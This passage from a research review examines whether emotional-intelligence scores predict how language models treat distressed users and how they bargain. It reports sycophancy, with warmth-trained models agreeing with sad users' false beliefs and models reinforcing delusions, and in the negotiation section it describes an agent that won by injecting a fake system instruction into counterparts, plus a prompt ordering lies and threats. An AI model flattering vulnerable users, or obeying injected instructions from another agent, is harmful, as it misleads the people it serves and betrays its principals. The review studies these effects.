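| Model | Met the standard, signs in one message | Met the standard, signs spread out |
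|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

The support workers' expectations hardly changed when the signs of distress were spread out instead of given in a single message, but four of the six models almost stopped meeting them. This is also a serious problem for emotional intelligence tests, because their items resemble the single message. A test-taker reads everything relevant about Lee or Eve in a few sentences and knows that the question is about emotion.

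The drop is probably somewhat exaggerated. Only the final reply counted, so a model got no credit for urging the user to see a doctor five messages earlier if it didn't repeat the advice. On DistressBench, too, in 21% of the multi-turn cases that Rein and colleagues examined, the model had offered a route to help earlier but left it out of the last reply. Peart and colleagues also turned off the models' reasoning and used no system prompt, the standing instructions that a commercial chatbot normally has. Anthropic made both the judge and the two best-scoring models, though one of the researchers checked 80 of the judge's classifications and agreed closely with them (0.93).

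Bentley, Rein, Peart and their colleagues did not give their models an emotional intelligence test or a self-report inventory. *CARE-Bench* (2025), which has models counsel simulated clients, lists three areas of assessment (the therapeutic relationship, empathic understanding and counselling skills) and includes neither measure among them. FACET is therefore the only one of these evaluations that allows a comparison with keyed emotional questions, and none of them shows whether a model that describes itself as caring is safer for a suicidal user. Adding an inventory to DistressBench would take little work, and its 25 models would give a better, though still rough, estimate than FACET's nine.

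### Training a model to sound warm

Raters and users may take a warm reply as a sign that the model is competent. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether warmth and accuracy go together. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations so that they sounded warmer, with more empathy and validation but the same content. They then used the rewritten replies to train GPT-4o and four open models with 8 billion to 70 billion parameters. Human raters confirmed that the trained models sounded warmer.

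The researchers gave the original and warm versions the same questions on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The warm versions gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often on average. The increase was largest in medicine, at 8.6 points. (The article's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, which is more than the average for any of the four subjects.)

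The gap widened when the user seemed vulnerable. When users expressed sadness with their question, the warm versions made 11.9 points more errors than the originals. The warm versions were also 11 points more likely to agree with users who stated a false belief. In the paper's example, a user who is feeling down says he thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects him, while the warm one sympathises and tells him he is right.

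Any further training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold, matter-of-fact versions of the same replies. These cold models did about as well as the originals, and sometimes better. The warm models did as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest scored lower on knowledge. Warmth training seems to have changed the models' answers to users more than their underlying knowledge. Simply instructing a model to be warm had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

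A developer can therefore raise a model's warmth and make its answers worse at the same time, so a warmth rating is a poor measure of competence, especially for a model trained to sound warm. But the experiment compared versions of the same model, so it doesn't show that the warmest of several different chatbots is the least accurate.

The questions also had factual answers, unlike much of what comes up in emotional support. The risk is still relevant because distressed people often state beliefs that may be false. For example, a model that tends to agree with sad people may confirm a user's belief that all her friends secretly dislike her. Ibrahim and colleagues found early signs of this in requests for personal advice, where warm models wrongly affirmed users more often.

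This side effect of warmth training may be avoidable. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that warmth training also made it easier to talk models into producing harmful content, a weakness that Ibrahim and colleagues had not found on a standard test of harmful requests. Cheung and Yang suspected that the training conversations were partly responsible. They rewrote the users' messages to be disagreeable and paired them with warm, calming replies, so that models would be trained on examples of warmth that didn't simply go along with the user. To reduce inaccuracy, Ibrahim and colleagues similarly suggest training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists.

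## Studies with real people seeking support

The judgments of chatbot replies so far came from clinicians, support workers and language models rather than from people who needed the support. People who need support can report whether a reply made them feel heard, which is one outcome that a model's test score or self-report might predict. A developer might care more about how experts judge the reply, whether it keeps the user safe, or how the user is doing a month later.

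These outcomes can conflict. Suppose a user writes that she has stopped taking her antidepressants without telling her doctor and has never felt better. She may feel understood if the model celebrates with her, but a psychiatrist would probably call that reply dangerous. Urging her to contact her doctor may irritate her at first but prevent a later relapse.

### Seekers, crowdworkers and experts

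The group that ran the Lend an Ear experiment also studied how far people who receive support agree with people who judge it. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) took 200 text conversations in which one person shared a problem and another tried to help. Three experts, crowdworkers (people paid to do small online tasks) and three language models rated the helpers' messages on 21 aspects, such as whether they gave unsolicited advice. In one of the four sets of conversations, the support seekers had also rated the replies.

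The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the matches that two raters would produce by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues' *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, which uses simulated conversations, most experts agreed with an LLM judge in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. Chance would have produced agreement about half the time, so kappa was (0.833 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.67. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

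Kumar and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted kappa because a 6 and a 7 are nearly the same rating on a scale from 1 to 7. In their version, a three-point difference counts nine times as much as a one-point difference.

| Who is compared | Median weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| Experts with each other | 0.58 |
| Experts and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.60 |
| Experts and crowdworkers | 0.33 |
| Seekers and crowdworkers | 0.33 |
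| Seekers and experts | 0.11 |

The figures for seekers cover only six aspects of the replies, and the others cover all 21. (The article's discussion gives 0.20 for experts and crowdworkers, but its detailed results have a median of 0.33.)

Seekers and experts barely agreed, but part of the reason may be that seekers are generous. Weighted kappa falls when one rater gives higher marks than the other, even if they rank the replies in the same order. For two raters whose marks are equally spread out,

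weighted kappa = correlation × 2 / (2 + *d*²)

where *d* is the gap between their average marks in standard deviations. If seekers' marks averaged one standard deviation higher than the experts', a kappa of 0.11 would correspond to a correlation of about 0.17. With a gap of two standard deviations, the correlation would be 0.33, which is still modest.

Crowdworkers were generous too, giving higher marks than the experts on 18 of the 21 aspects. Kumar and colleagues warn that this shared generosity may explain why seekers seem to agree more with crowdworkers than with experts. In 48% of the conversations that experts found dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought the helper had validated the person's feelings or shown understanding. When one helper remarked that everyone wishes things were different, the experts thought the helper was brushing the problem aside, but one crowdworker saw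 the remark as validation, as a seeker might well too.

A benchmark scored by experts therefore measures quality as experts define it, and its scores may be a poor measure of whether users felt heard. The same is true of an LLM judge chosen for its agreement with experts, such as the one Lv and colleagues chose for FACET. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2026) compared four LLM judges with experts across 70,000 ratings and found that the judges inflated scores and rated empathy less precisely than guidance.

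But these kappas measure agreement on single replies. A benchmark averages hundreds of replies for each model, so random disagreements would largely cancel out, and experts and seekers could still rank models similarly. Kumar and colleagues did not test whether they do.

A listener's self-rated empathy may be more closely related to the speaker's impression of her than to a trained judge's. Hasan, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Really Empathic?*, asked people to tell a listener about an emotional experience. The listeners filled in the Toronto Empathy Questionnaire, which Williams and Rosman gave to models, and the speakers rated how empathic the listeners had been. Speakers felt more at ease with high-scoring listeners and saw more care and compassion in them, but did not feel significantly better understood. This is weak evidence, because the 34 pairs came from only 18 people,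 who chose their own roles. Researchers could easily repeat the study with a chatbot as the listener.

### The same reply under a different label

How heard people feel also depends on who they think wrote the reply. In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (2024), Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak gave replies to people who had described a situation. Replies written by AI made them feel more heard than replies written by other people, but labeling a reply as AI-written made them feel less heard. Rubin and colleagues (2025) similarly found that recipients judged AI-written replies more empathic when told that a person, rather than an AI, had written them.

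The effect doesn't always appear. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), participants rated AI-written relationship advice above human-written advice whatever the label said. However, 31% of participants failed a check of their memory of the task, and the researchers suspect that the labels made too little impression. The label may also matter less to people judging advice than to people who hope that another person cares about them.

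*AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) cites a study by Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht in which people chose to receive empathy from a human even though they rated AI empathy higher.

No test of a model could predict the effect of labelling its responses as AI, because the words are the same with or without the label. This matters little when comparing chatbots, as long as users know that all of them are AI. But ratings by people who don't know the source will probably overstate how heard a chatbot's users feel.

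### A fitness coach with more or less empathy

Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, compared rated empathy with users' reactions. They built three WhatsApp coaches on GPT-4o to encourage inactive people to exercise. They told one not to be empathetic and left another with the model's ordinary manner. The third looked for openings for empathy, such as self-criticism, and responded as health professionals tend to. Each participant was due to use all three, switching every week for six weeks. Of the 33 people who started, 13 provided enough data for the main analysis.

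Gemini 2.5 Pro rated 237 conversations for warmth, showing understanding and exploring the user's feelings. The coach instructed not to be empathetic scored clearly lower on all three, while the other two coaches did not differ significantly from each other. After each conversation, users rated how useful the advice was, how strongly they intended to follow it and how confident they were that they could. Warmth correlated with usefulness at 0.25, intention at 0.16 and confidence at 0.14. Showing understanding correlated with usefulness at 0.14.

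These correlations are small, with the largest accounting for about 6% of the variance. The significance levels also appear to have been calculated as if the 237 conversations were independent, although at most 33 people took part. Even if they were independent, only the correlation between warmth and usefulness would remain significant after a standard correction for testing nine correlations.

The coach with the least empathy had the highest average rating for usefulness, 4.06 out of 5 compared with 3.87 for the most empathetic coach, though the difference was not significant. The positive correlation therefore probably comes from differences between users or conversations. For example, a keen participant may tell the coach more about herself, receive warmer replies as a result, and like the advice because she was already keen.

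Li and colleagues emphasise that users often could not tell the versions of the coach apart, yet their intention to follow the advice and their confidence rose slightly faster with the most empathetic one (p = 0.03 and 0.05). They conclude that empathy may influence people who don't notice it. That is possible, but participants' self-reported average step counts did not differ significantly between the versions. All three versions ran on the same model, and the researchers gave it neither an emotional intelligence test nor a self-report inventory.

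### Feeling understood without feeling better

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger trial. The researchers made five versions of Llama 3.1 70B by adding or subtracting a pattern in its internal computations. The versions ranged from cold and formal to warm and sociable, and the warmest also claimed experiences of its own and tried to build a relationship with the user. Before anyone used the chatbots for long, a preliminary study with 297 people confirmed that the versions differed as intended.

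The researchers then randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults one of the versions to talk with for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones. All but the last two outcomes are on 100-point scales.

| Outcome | Effect of relationship-seeking |
|---|---|
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 points |
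| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 points |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Mood after a conversation | +2.5 points |
| How helpful the chatbot was | +0.2 points (not significant) |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 standard deviations (−0.05 to 0.05) |
| Social health after four weeks | 0.04 standard deviations (−0.02 to 0.10) |

This is strong evidence that making users feel more understood does not always lead to better well-being later. A developer could have used warmth ratings of the five versions to predict which ones would make users feel understood, but not which would leave them in better emotional health, because the two groups of versions had almost exactly the same effect on emotional health.

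Relationship-seeking versions were 11 points more engaging in the first conversation but only 4 points more by the twentieth, so a single-session study would have exaggerated their appeal. Engagement and attachment both peaked with the moderately relationship-seeking version, a pattern that a simple correlation can miss.

The researchers also randomly assigned the topic of conversation. People who discussed emotional and personal matters ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with a rough baseline of people who had only one conversation, the emotional conversations made no difference, while the political ones seemed to help. This suggests that the emotional conversations did no harm but lacked the benefit of the political ones, although people were not randomly assigned to have one conversation or a month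 of them.

The participants represented the general public, so the results may not hold for people in acute distress. Relationship-seeking is also different from emotional skill. A chatbot would count as more relationship-seeking if it described feelings it has never had, which a good counsellor would not do. Kirk and colleagues therefore do not rule out that more skilful replies would improve well-being.

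### Trials of support chatbots

Chatbots built to provide support have reduced symptoms in several trials. *The Digital Mirror* describes a randomised trial in which Heinz and colleagues tested a month of treatment with a therapy chatbot in 210 patients with conditions such as depression and anxiety. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, Menzel and Schimpf (2026) gave people a single session with a chatbot that helps them rethink a breakup. Among those who completed the study, distress a week later had fallen by 0.70 standard deviations more than in a control group that only answered surveys. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports better well-being among students who used an app called Flourish.

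A trial of one chatbot can show that it helps, but researchers have to compare chatbots to learn which qualities make them helpful. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or no chatbot, and measured depression, anxiety and well-being. But two chatbots are too few to validate a test, because any test that happened to give the more helpful one a higher score would seem to predict the result.

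Studies can also relate users' outcomes to what happened in their conversations. *Conversational AI Agents for Mental Well-Being* (2025), a pilot trial with 60 Afghan women, compared GPT-4 with and without instructions to listen supportively, and included a waiting-list group. The researchers measured how closely the chatbot's language and the user's matched. Closer matching was associated with a larger fall in anxiety and depression. The matching may have helped the women, but women who were already recovering may also have written in a way that was easier to match.

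Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, followed 299 adults who used a chatbot from Slingshot AI. Depression fell by 0.93 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.79 within ten weeks. The study had no control group, so it is unclear how much of this improvement the chatbot caused. People often seek help when they feel worst and then improve anyway. Users who reported a good working relationship with the chatbot early on tended to do better later.

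Hull and colleagues compared different users of one chatbot, so the correlation they found need not conflict with the British trial, where chatbots that made people feel more understood did not improve their health. Someone who is motivated to get better may both form a good working relationship and recover faster, whichever chatbot she uses. Developers therefore can't use such a correlation to choose between models.

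The summaries of these trials don't mention the chatbots taking an emotional intelligence test or self-report inventory beforehand. The trials show that some chatbots can help, but they don't show that a high score on either measure would have identified those chatbots.

### What developers publish

Many people who need support use ordinary chatbots. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for help with their mental health, including almost half of those with severe psychological distress.

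Developers have data on far more of these conversations than any trial has. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than a billion. If the share has not changed, over 1.5 million people have such conversations each week.

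In 2025, OpenAI estimated how often an updated GPT-5 failed to fully follow the company's guidelines for good responses, both in difficult test conversations and in actual ChatGPT traffic. The two estimates allow a rough comparison between a test and real use.

| Area | Failures on the test, before and after | Reduction on the test | Estimated reduction in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 73% and 8% | 89% | 65% |
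| Suicide and self-harm | 23% and 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% and 3% | 94% | About 80% |

Failures fell substantially in both settings, which is encouraging evidence that a test made of conversations can predict behaviour with real users, although the improvement with real users was smaller than the test showed in two of the three areas. But success in both settings means following the same guidelines, and OpenAI does not report whether the users felt heard or what happened to them afterwards.

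Clinicians who reviewed responses for OpenAI agreed on whether a response was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. These percentages can overstate reliability because some agreement happens by chance. If each clinician approved half the responses, chance agreement would be 50%, and kappa, which corrects for chance, would be between 0.42 and 0.54. If each approved 80%, chance agreement would be 68%, and kappa would be only 0.09 to 0.28.

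In August 2026, the research group Transluce published safety scores for 77 versions of models from eight developers. To make its simulated users more realistic, Transluce used anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how people discuss mental health with ChatGPT and Claude. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Reinforcing a delusion is harmful enough to be worth measuring in itself, but these scores don't show how the real users fared.

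### The missing comparison

None of these studies shows whether a model's score on an emotional intelligence test, or its description of itself, predicts how it affects people who seek its support. To find out, researchers could give 25 models a performance test, a self-report inventory and a benchmark such as DistressBench, each in a separate conversation. They would then randomly assign people who want support to one of the models without telling them which. Users would report whether they felt heard after the first conversation, then fill in a symptom questionnaire a month later. Clinicians would check the transcripts for safety. The researchers could then correlate each measure with each outcome across the models. Studies of therapists already use a similar design.

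The number of users matters as well as the number of models, because each model's average outcome is only an estimate. Its reliability is

*s*² / (*s*² + 1/*n*)

where *n* is the number of users per model and *s* is the spread of the models' true effects, relative to the spread among users. Suppose that models differ in their effect on well-being by a standard deviation of 0.1. With 100 users per model the reliability would be 0.5, and with 400 it would be 0.8. A study of 25 models would then need 10,000 people. Fewer would be enough for feeling heard if models differ more in that respect, as the British trial suggests. Even a study of this size could reliably detect only a strong link, because it would still compare just 25 models.

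Researchers could not ethically assign distressed people to a model that fails basic safety checks. Leaving out such models would narrow the range of scores, so the study might underestimate how well a test identifies dangerous models. Researchers would still need to test safety with simulated users.

A developer could run the study more cheaply by releasing several versions of a chatbot to random groups of consenting users, which would also show how people use it outside a trial. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) notes that people engage with self-directed digital mental health programmes much less in everyday life than in trials. A chatbot that helps participants who are expected to return every day may therefore do less for someone who opens it only once.

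## Negotiation experiments

Researchers can score the result of a negotiation without asking participants how they feel, so bargaining is a useful test of whether measures of emotional competence predict behaviour. In people, emotional intelligence and cognitive ability both predict negotiation results to some extent. In most experiments with language models, researchers instead study how telling a model to be agreeable or cold affects the way it bargains.

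A company that wants a model to negotiate with its suppliers could ask several models, without a persona prompt, how considerate they are and pick the one that rates itself highest. It could also pick the model that scores best on a test of emotional intelligence or theory of mind. Or it could keep the model it already uses and instruct it to be considerate. Self-ratings and test scores are ways of choosing between models, but an instruction changes how one model behaves, so even a very effective instruction would not help the company choose a model.

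### A dispute over a basketball jersey

*Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) compared people and models in the same dispute. In the scenario, a buyer has paid $75 for a Kobe Bryant jersey for a terminally ill nephew and thinks the listing was misleading. The buyer and seller have posted angry reviews of each other and now bargain over a refund, the reviews and who should apologise. The 248 human conversations came from the KODIS dataset, whose participants had described their own personalities on a Big Five questionnaire.

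The researchers ran 500 disputes between copies of GPT-4o mini (which they call GPT-4), 250 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 250 with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Newer models have replaced all three. Each copy received 15 personality adjectives, three for each trait, some preceded by "very" or "a bit". The researchers matched the mix of personalities to that of the human participants and scored each side from 0 to 100 by how well the outcome met its priorities.

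None of the five traits predicted people's scores. In all three models, more agreeable agents scored lower, by 4.38 points per unit of agreeableness for GPT-4o mini, 4.48 for Gemini and 2.50 for Claude. For GPT-4o mini, Kwon and colleagues report a drop of 2.62 points as buyer and 3.32 as seller. The seller's figure is probably a mistake, because the difference between the roles in the same analysis is 3.40, which would make the seller's drop 6.02. The average of 2.62 and 6.02 is also close to the overall drop of 4.38. With either figure, agreeableness lowered the score in both roles.

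People gained an estimated 0.69 points, and the p-value implies a 95% interval from about −2.5 to 3.9. If the units are comparable, this excludes losses as large as those of GPT-4o mini and Gemini, while Claude's loss is right at the interval's lower limit.

But the people had described their own personalities, while the models had been told which personalities to adopt. Someone who calls herself agreeable may still fight hard for a refund, and she might concede more if a researcher told her to act agreeable. Kwon and colleagues conclude that models with personality prompts are unreliable stand-ins for people, which seems right. Their study doesn't show that a model's description of itself would predict its bargaining any better or worse than a person's does.

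The scoring may also have produced some of the models' losses. In the human data, agreeable people cared more about getting an apology, so the researchers gave apologies more weight in agreeable agents' scores. An agent with a high weight on an apology that doesn't get one scores lower than an agent with little weight on it, even if both bargained identically and reached the same deal.

People's personalities did matter for one outcome, as those higher in neuroticism were less likely to accept an offer. None of the models showed this overall. The counterparts of more neurotic people accepted more often, so the researchers suggest that people may also appease neurotic partners. But only one side accepts the final offer, so these two findings are largely the same result.

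### When giving way pays

A simulated job interview gave the opposite result for agreeableness. In *SOTOPIA-S4* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2025), a candidate negotiated terms such as salary and start date with an AI hiring manager, and each point one side gained was a point the other lost. Highly agreeable candidates made a deal 95% of the time and averaged 5,228 of a possible 8,400 points. Disagreeable candidates never made a deal, yet averaged 4,180 points. It is unclear why they received points without a deal, so the deal rates are easier to trust than the scores.

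The two results are compatible, because a negotiator's expected result depends on more than the terms of a deal:

expected result = *p* × *v* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

where *p* is the chance of a deal, *v* is what the deal is worth to her and *b* is what she has if the talks fail. Giving way tends to raise *p* and lower *v*. Suppose a firm negotiator has a 50% chance of a deal worth 100, and a softer one has an 80% chance of a deal worth 80. If failure leaves them with nothing, the soft negotiator does better, 64 to 50. If failure leaves them with 70, the firm one does better, 85 to 78.

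In the jersey dispute, Claude's agents apparently never walked away, so they had little to gain from being agreeable. But the disagreeable job candidates lost every deal. Even a perfectly accurate measure of warmth could therefore predict success in one negotiation and failure in another.

### Haggling without agreeing

*When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu, 2026) examines the decision to accept a deal. Two copies of a model, given the same personality instruction, haggled as buyer and seller over consumer products such as a replacement remote control. The table gives the share of 100 negotiations in each condition that ended in a deal.

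| Model | No personality | Agreeable | Disagreeable | Disagreeable, neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 71% | 1% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31% | 60% | 0% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18% | 26% | 0% | 7% |

(Elsewhere the researchers give 40% for Claude without a personality.) A fourth model, Grok-3, never reached a deal under any instruction.

GPT-4o agents instructed to be disagreeable conceded from their opening offer in 90% of runs, almost as often as agents with no personality instruction (95%), but they accepted an offer in only 1%. A researcher who counted only concessions would have concluded that the instruction had almost no effect.

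These results show that two disagreeable agents rarely trade. Because both sides had the same personality, the results don't show whether a disagreeable agent gets a better price from an ordinary one.

### Does the instruction describe how to bargain?

The prompt for the disagreeable agents described them as "very uncooperative, very selfish", among other things. Those words come from a standard list of personality adjectives, but they are also close to instructions for bargaining. If a manager told a buyer to be selfish and uncooperative and the buyer failed to reach a deal, the instruction would be enough to explain the failure, without a theory of personality.

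In one of two checks on this explanation, Keluskar and colleagues replaced the adjectives with more neutral wording, such as "direct, candid, independent-minded" and "skeptical of consensus". Deals still became rarer in all three models, and the drop was 58% to 68% as large as the original. The hostile words therefore account for a good part of the effect but not all. However, a deal is a kind of consensus, so the neutral version also gives the models some instruction about how to bargain.

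In the other check, agents were told to keep making offers but never accept one. Claude agents given this order never moved from their opening offer, while disagreeable Claude agents moved in 36% of runs. The pattern was reversed for DeepSeek agents, which moved in 87% of runs under the order and 47% when disagreeable. The disagreeable agents were therefore not simply following a ban on accepting, but they may still have taken the adjectives in their prompt as advice to hold out for more.

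*Personality Expression Across Contexts* (Han, Kwon and Gratch, 2026) gives some evidence against the explanation that buyers simply follow the wording of their personality prompts. It used a version of the jersey dispute in which only the buyer was given a personality. Highly agreeable buyers, whose prompt included "cooperative" and "trusting", gave up more than 40% of the refund by the final turns. Disagreeable buyers, whose prompt included "argumentative" and "suspicious", mostly gave up less than 10%. The wording could explain both results. But buyers described as "anxious, moody, insecure" also gave up less than 10%, although those words don't imply holding firm and might even suggest giving in.

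This is weak evidence, since Han and colleagues do not name the model or say how many negotiations they ran. Their agreement rates are all multiples of 10%, which suggests about ten negotiations per condition. Even the highly agreeable buyers reached a deal only 20% of the time.

The same study also tested the same personalities in small talk, a conversation with someone upset, and a joint decision about which artworks to save from a fire. In the artwork task, two agents started with opposite rankings of five works, so adopting the other agent's ranking outright would mean moving 12 points from the starting order. Agreeable agents moved 6 or 7 points, and disagreeable agents moved less than 3. Agreeableness therefore increased compromise in a cooperative task as well as a hostile one.

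An LLM judge also rated how clearly each personality came through. Its ratings differed less between personalities in the refund dispute and the conversation with someone upset than in small talk or the artwork task. Agreeable and disagreeable buyers still differed greatly in what they conceded, so how agreeable an agent sounds may be a poor guide to how much it will concede.

The explanation looks largely right for agreeableness, but it doesn't account for everything. A better test would be to tell one group of agents to insist on a good price, without any personality words, and compare them with agents told to be selfish. If the two groups bargained alike, the personality would add nothing.

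### Why the persona worked here and not on sycophancy

In *The Personality Illusion*, a persona described as "agreeable, cooperative, empathetic" barely changed how often models gave in to users on moral dilemmas. The wording explains part of the contrast with negotiation. A model can apply "cooperative" to a counterpart's offer, but the word is little help in judging whether a moral argument is sound. Still, "agreeable" is close to an instruction to agree, so the wording cannot explain the whole contrast.

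Tasks also differ in how much a model's personality can affect the result. A model judging a dilemma has reasons to keep its first answer, while a model acting as a buyer has no correct price to defend. Keluskar and colleagues found something similar when teams of agents wrote software, which had to work regardless of how the agents treated each other. Disagreeable Claude agents insulted each other, with one calling a teammate an "incompetent fool", but the team completed 12.4 milestones on average, compared with 12.1 for ordinary agents. Only one of the four models did significantly worse when its agents were disagreeable.

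When the teams had to propose research ideas instead, a task with no such constraint, disagreeable GPT-4o agents completed 3.5 milestones, compared with 10.5 for ordinary ones. Claude was unaffected on this task too, so the effect of disagreeableness doesn't depend only on the kind of task.

Keluskar and colleagues suggest another reason. Training may already make models so cooperative that asking for more does little. This would fit the sycophancy result, where the persona was agreeable, but it fits their own bargaining results less well. Agreeable prompts roughly doubled the deal rates of GPT-4o and Claude, although the researchers count only GPT-4o's increase as significant. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give the same models the same persona on both tasks.

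An instruction can affect both a model's self-rating and its concessions, as it could with Zou and colleagues' chatbots. A correlation between the two would therefore not show that the self-rating of a model without a persona predicts how it bargains.

### The negotiation competition

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, in which 278 volunteers from more than 40 countries wrote the instructions for 451 agents. The agents conducted 180,098 negotiations with one another. Some were over the price of a table or chair, and others were over several terms of a rental or employment contract.

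GPT-4.5 scored each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth and dominance. Warmth meant being friendly and sympathetic and showing empathy for the other side's needs, while dominance meant being firm and pressing one's own interests. Warmth is the closest measure in these experiments to what an empathy inventory covers, although the score describes the prompt rather than the model's view of itself.

Warm agents reached more deals. Across all negotiations, they also earned more for themselves, created more total value and left a better impression on their counterparts. The table shows the size of these effects in contract negotiations, based on an earlier version of the analysis that covered about 120,000 negotiations. It gives the predicted change when a prompt's warmth rises from 0 to 100 and its dominance stays the same.

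| Outcome | All negotiations | Only those that ended in a deal |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own points | +259 | −61 |
| Total value created | +547 | +1 (not significant) |
| Counterpart's impression | +0.6 | +0.01 (not significant) |

Warm agents earned more than cold ones almost entirely because fewer of their talks failed. According to the same analysis, the coldest agents reached a deal in about 57% of contract negotiations and the warmest in about 73%. A deal was worth about 1,800 points to a cold agent and 1,740 to a warm one. If failed talks earned nothing, the coldest agents would average about 1,030 points and the warmest 1,270, a difference of 240, which is close to the 259 in the table. The counterpart's good impression also seems to have depended on reaching a deal.

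Ruthless agents may close deals only with opponents who give way, which would raise their average points per deal. The warm agents' loss of 61 points per deal therefore may not mean that they accepted worse terms from the same opponents.

Dominant agents claimed more value when haggling over a price and earned more from the contracts they agreed to. Vaccaro and colleagues say that dominance also tended to cause impasses, but the evidence is less clear. They report no significant effect of dominance on outcomes other than value claimed, and the earlier analysis found no link between dominance and reaching a deal.

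These patterns are reliable across thousands of negotiations but are poor predictors of any single one. In the earlier analysis, warmth and dominance together explained less than 1% of the variation in each outcome. The counterparts were also AI agents, and AI agents judged their impressions. In a validation study, AI ratings of this kind correlated with human ratings at 0.58, which is encouraging but leaves about two-thirds of the variance unexplained.

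Nobody assigned warmth at random, so people who wrote warm prompts may also have written better ones. One agent's prompt included the instruction "Be the worst negotiator possible". It scored zero for both warmth and dominance, so it counted as cold, but that instruction was a bigger problem than its coldness. Another agent, called The Art of the Deal, scored zero for warmth and 100 for dominance, but its prompt also included instructions to lie, threaten and make personal attacks. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) reports that other agents routinely walked away from it, which may have been due more to the threats than to the lack of warmth.

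The prompts of successful agents also contained bargaining advice. An agent called Therapist 2.0 scored 95 for warmth and 85 for dominance. Its prompt told it to build rapport above all, but also to use what it learned from listening to get as much value as possible. It did well at reaching deals, claiming value and leaving a good impression. Many negotiation textbooks recommend this combination, but one agent isn't enough to tell which part of the prompt worked.

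The agent that claimed the most value, Inject+Voss, relied on sending counterparts a message disguised as a system instruction, which asked them to list their offers from first to final. This trick required no skill with emotions. The agent ranked in the bottom 4% on counterparts' impressions, so an agent can evidently claim a lot of value without being liked.

In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Walsh reports that Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, expects warmth to matter less when one side has such poor alternatives that it will keep negotiating however badly the other behaves.

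The competition's results support telling a bargaining agent to be warm, at least when failed talks leave the agent worse off. Because all the agents ran on the same model, the results don't show that a model that is warmer by default, or calls itself warmer, would win more.

### Setting warmth by number

Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, propose a method that would remove the competition's main weakness. Researchers would set the levels of warmth and dominance themselves, such as 50 out of 100 on each, and keep the rest of the prompt the same. Five levels of each trait would give 25 personalities. Pairing every personality as buyer with every personality as seller would give 625 combinations, too many to test with people but easy to test with agents.

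Such a design could also vary what each side has if the talks fail, which the formula for the expected result suggests is important. Findings from studies of people are mixed. Vaccaro and Curhan cite one study in which communicating warmly led to worse economic results in price haggling, and another in which showing positive emotion helped negotiators close deals.

Vaccaro and Curhan point out that raising warmth from 60 to 70 may not change behaviour as much as raising it from 70 to 80, and that another model may respond differently to the same number. They suggest checking the settings with questionnaires, human ratings and transcript analysis. Questionnaires are the weakest of these checks. Song and colleagues found that persona prompts moved models' questionnaire answers in the expected direction but changed their replies to users in unrelated ways. A model told to have a warmth of 80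 could therefore report high warmth on a questionnaire and still bargain coldly.

Vaccaro and Curhan also expect an agent to keep its assigned personality whatever its counterpart does, because it doesn't get tired or upset. But the counterpart's insults stay in the conversation and can affect the agent's later replies. Researchers should check the transcripts for changes in personality before they treat the assigned number as the agent's actual warmth.

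### Test scores as predictors

None of the experiments described above tests whether a model's score for emotional intelligence or theory of mind predicts how well it bargains. There is reason to expect some link, because a negotiator who wants to trade a concession on salary for one on start date has to work out which the other side cares about more.

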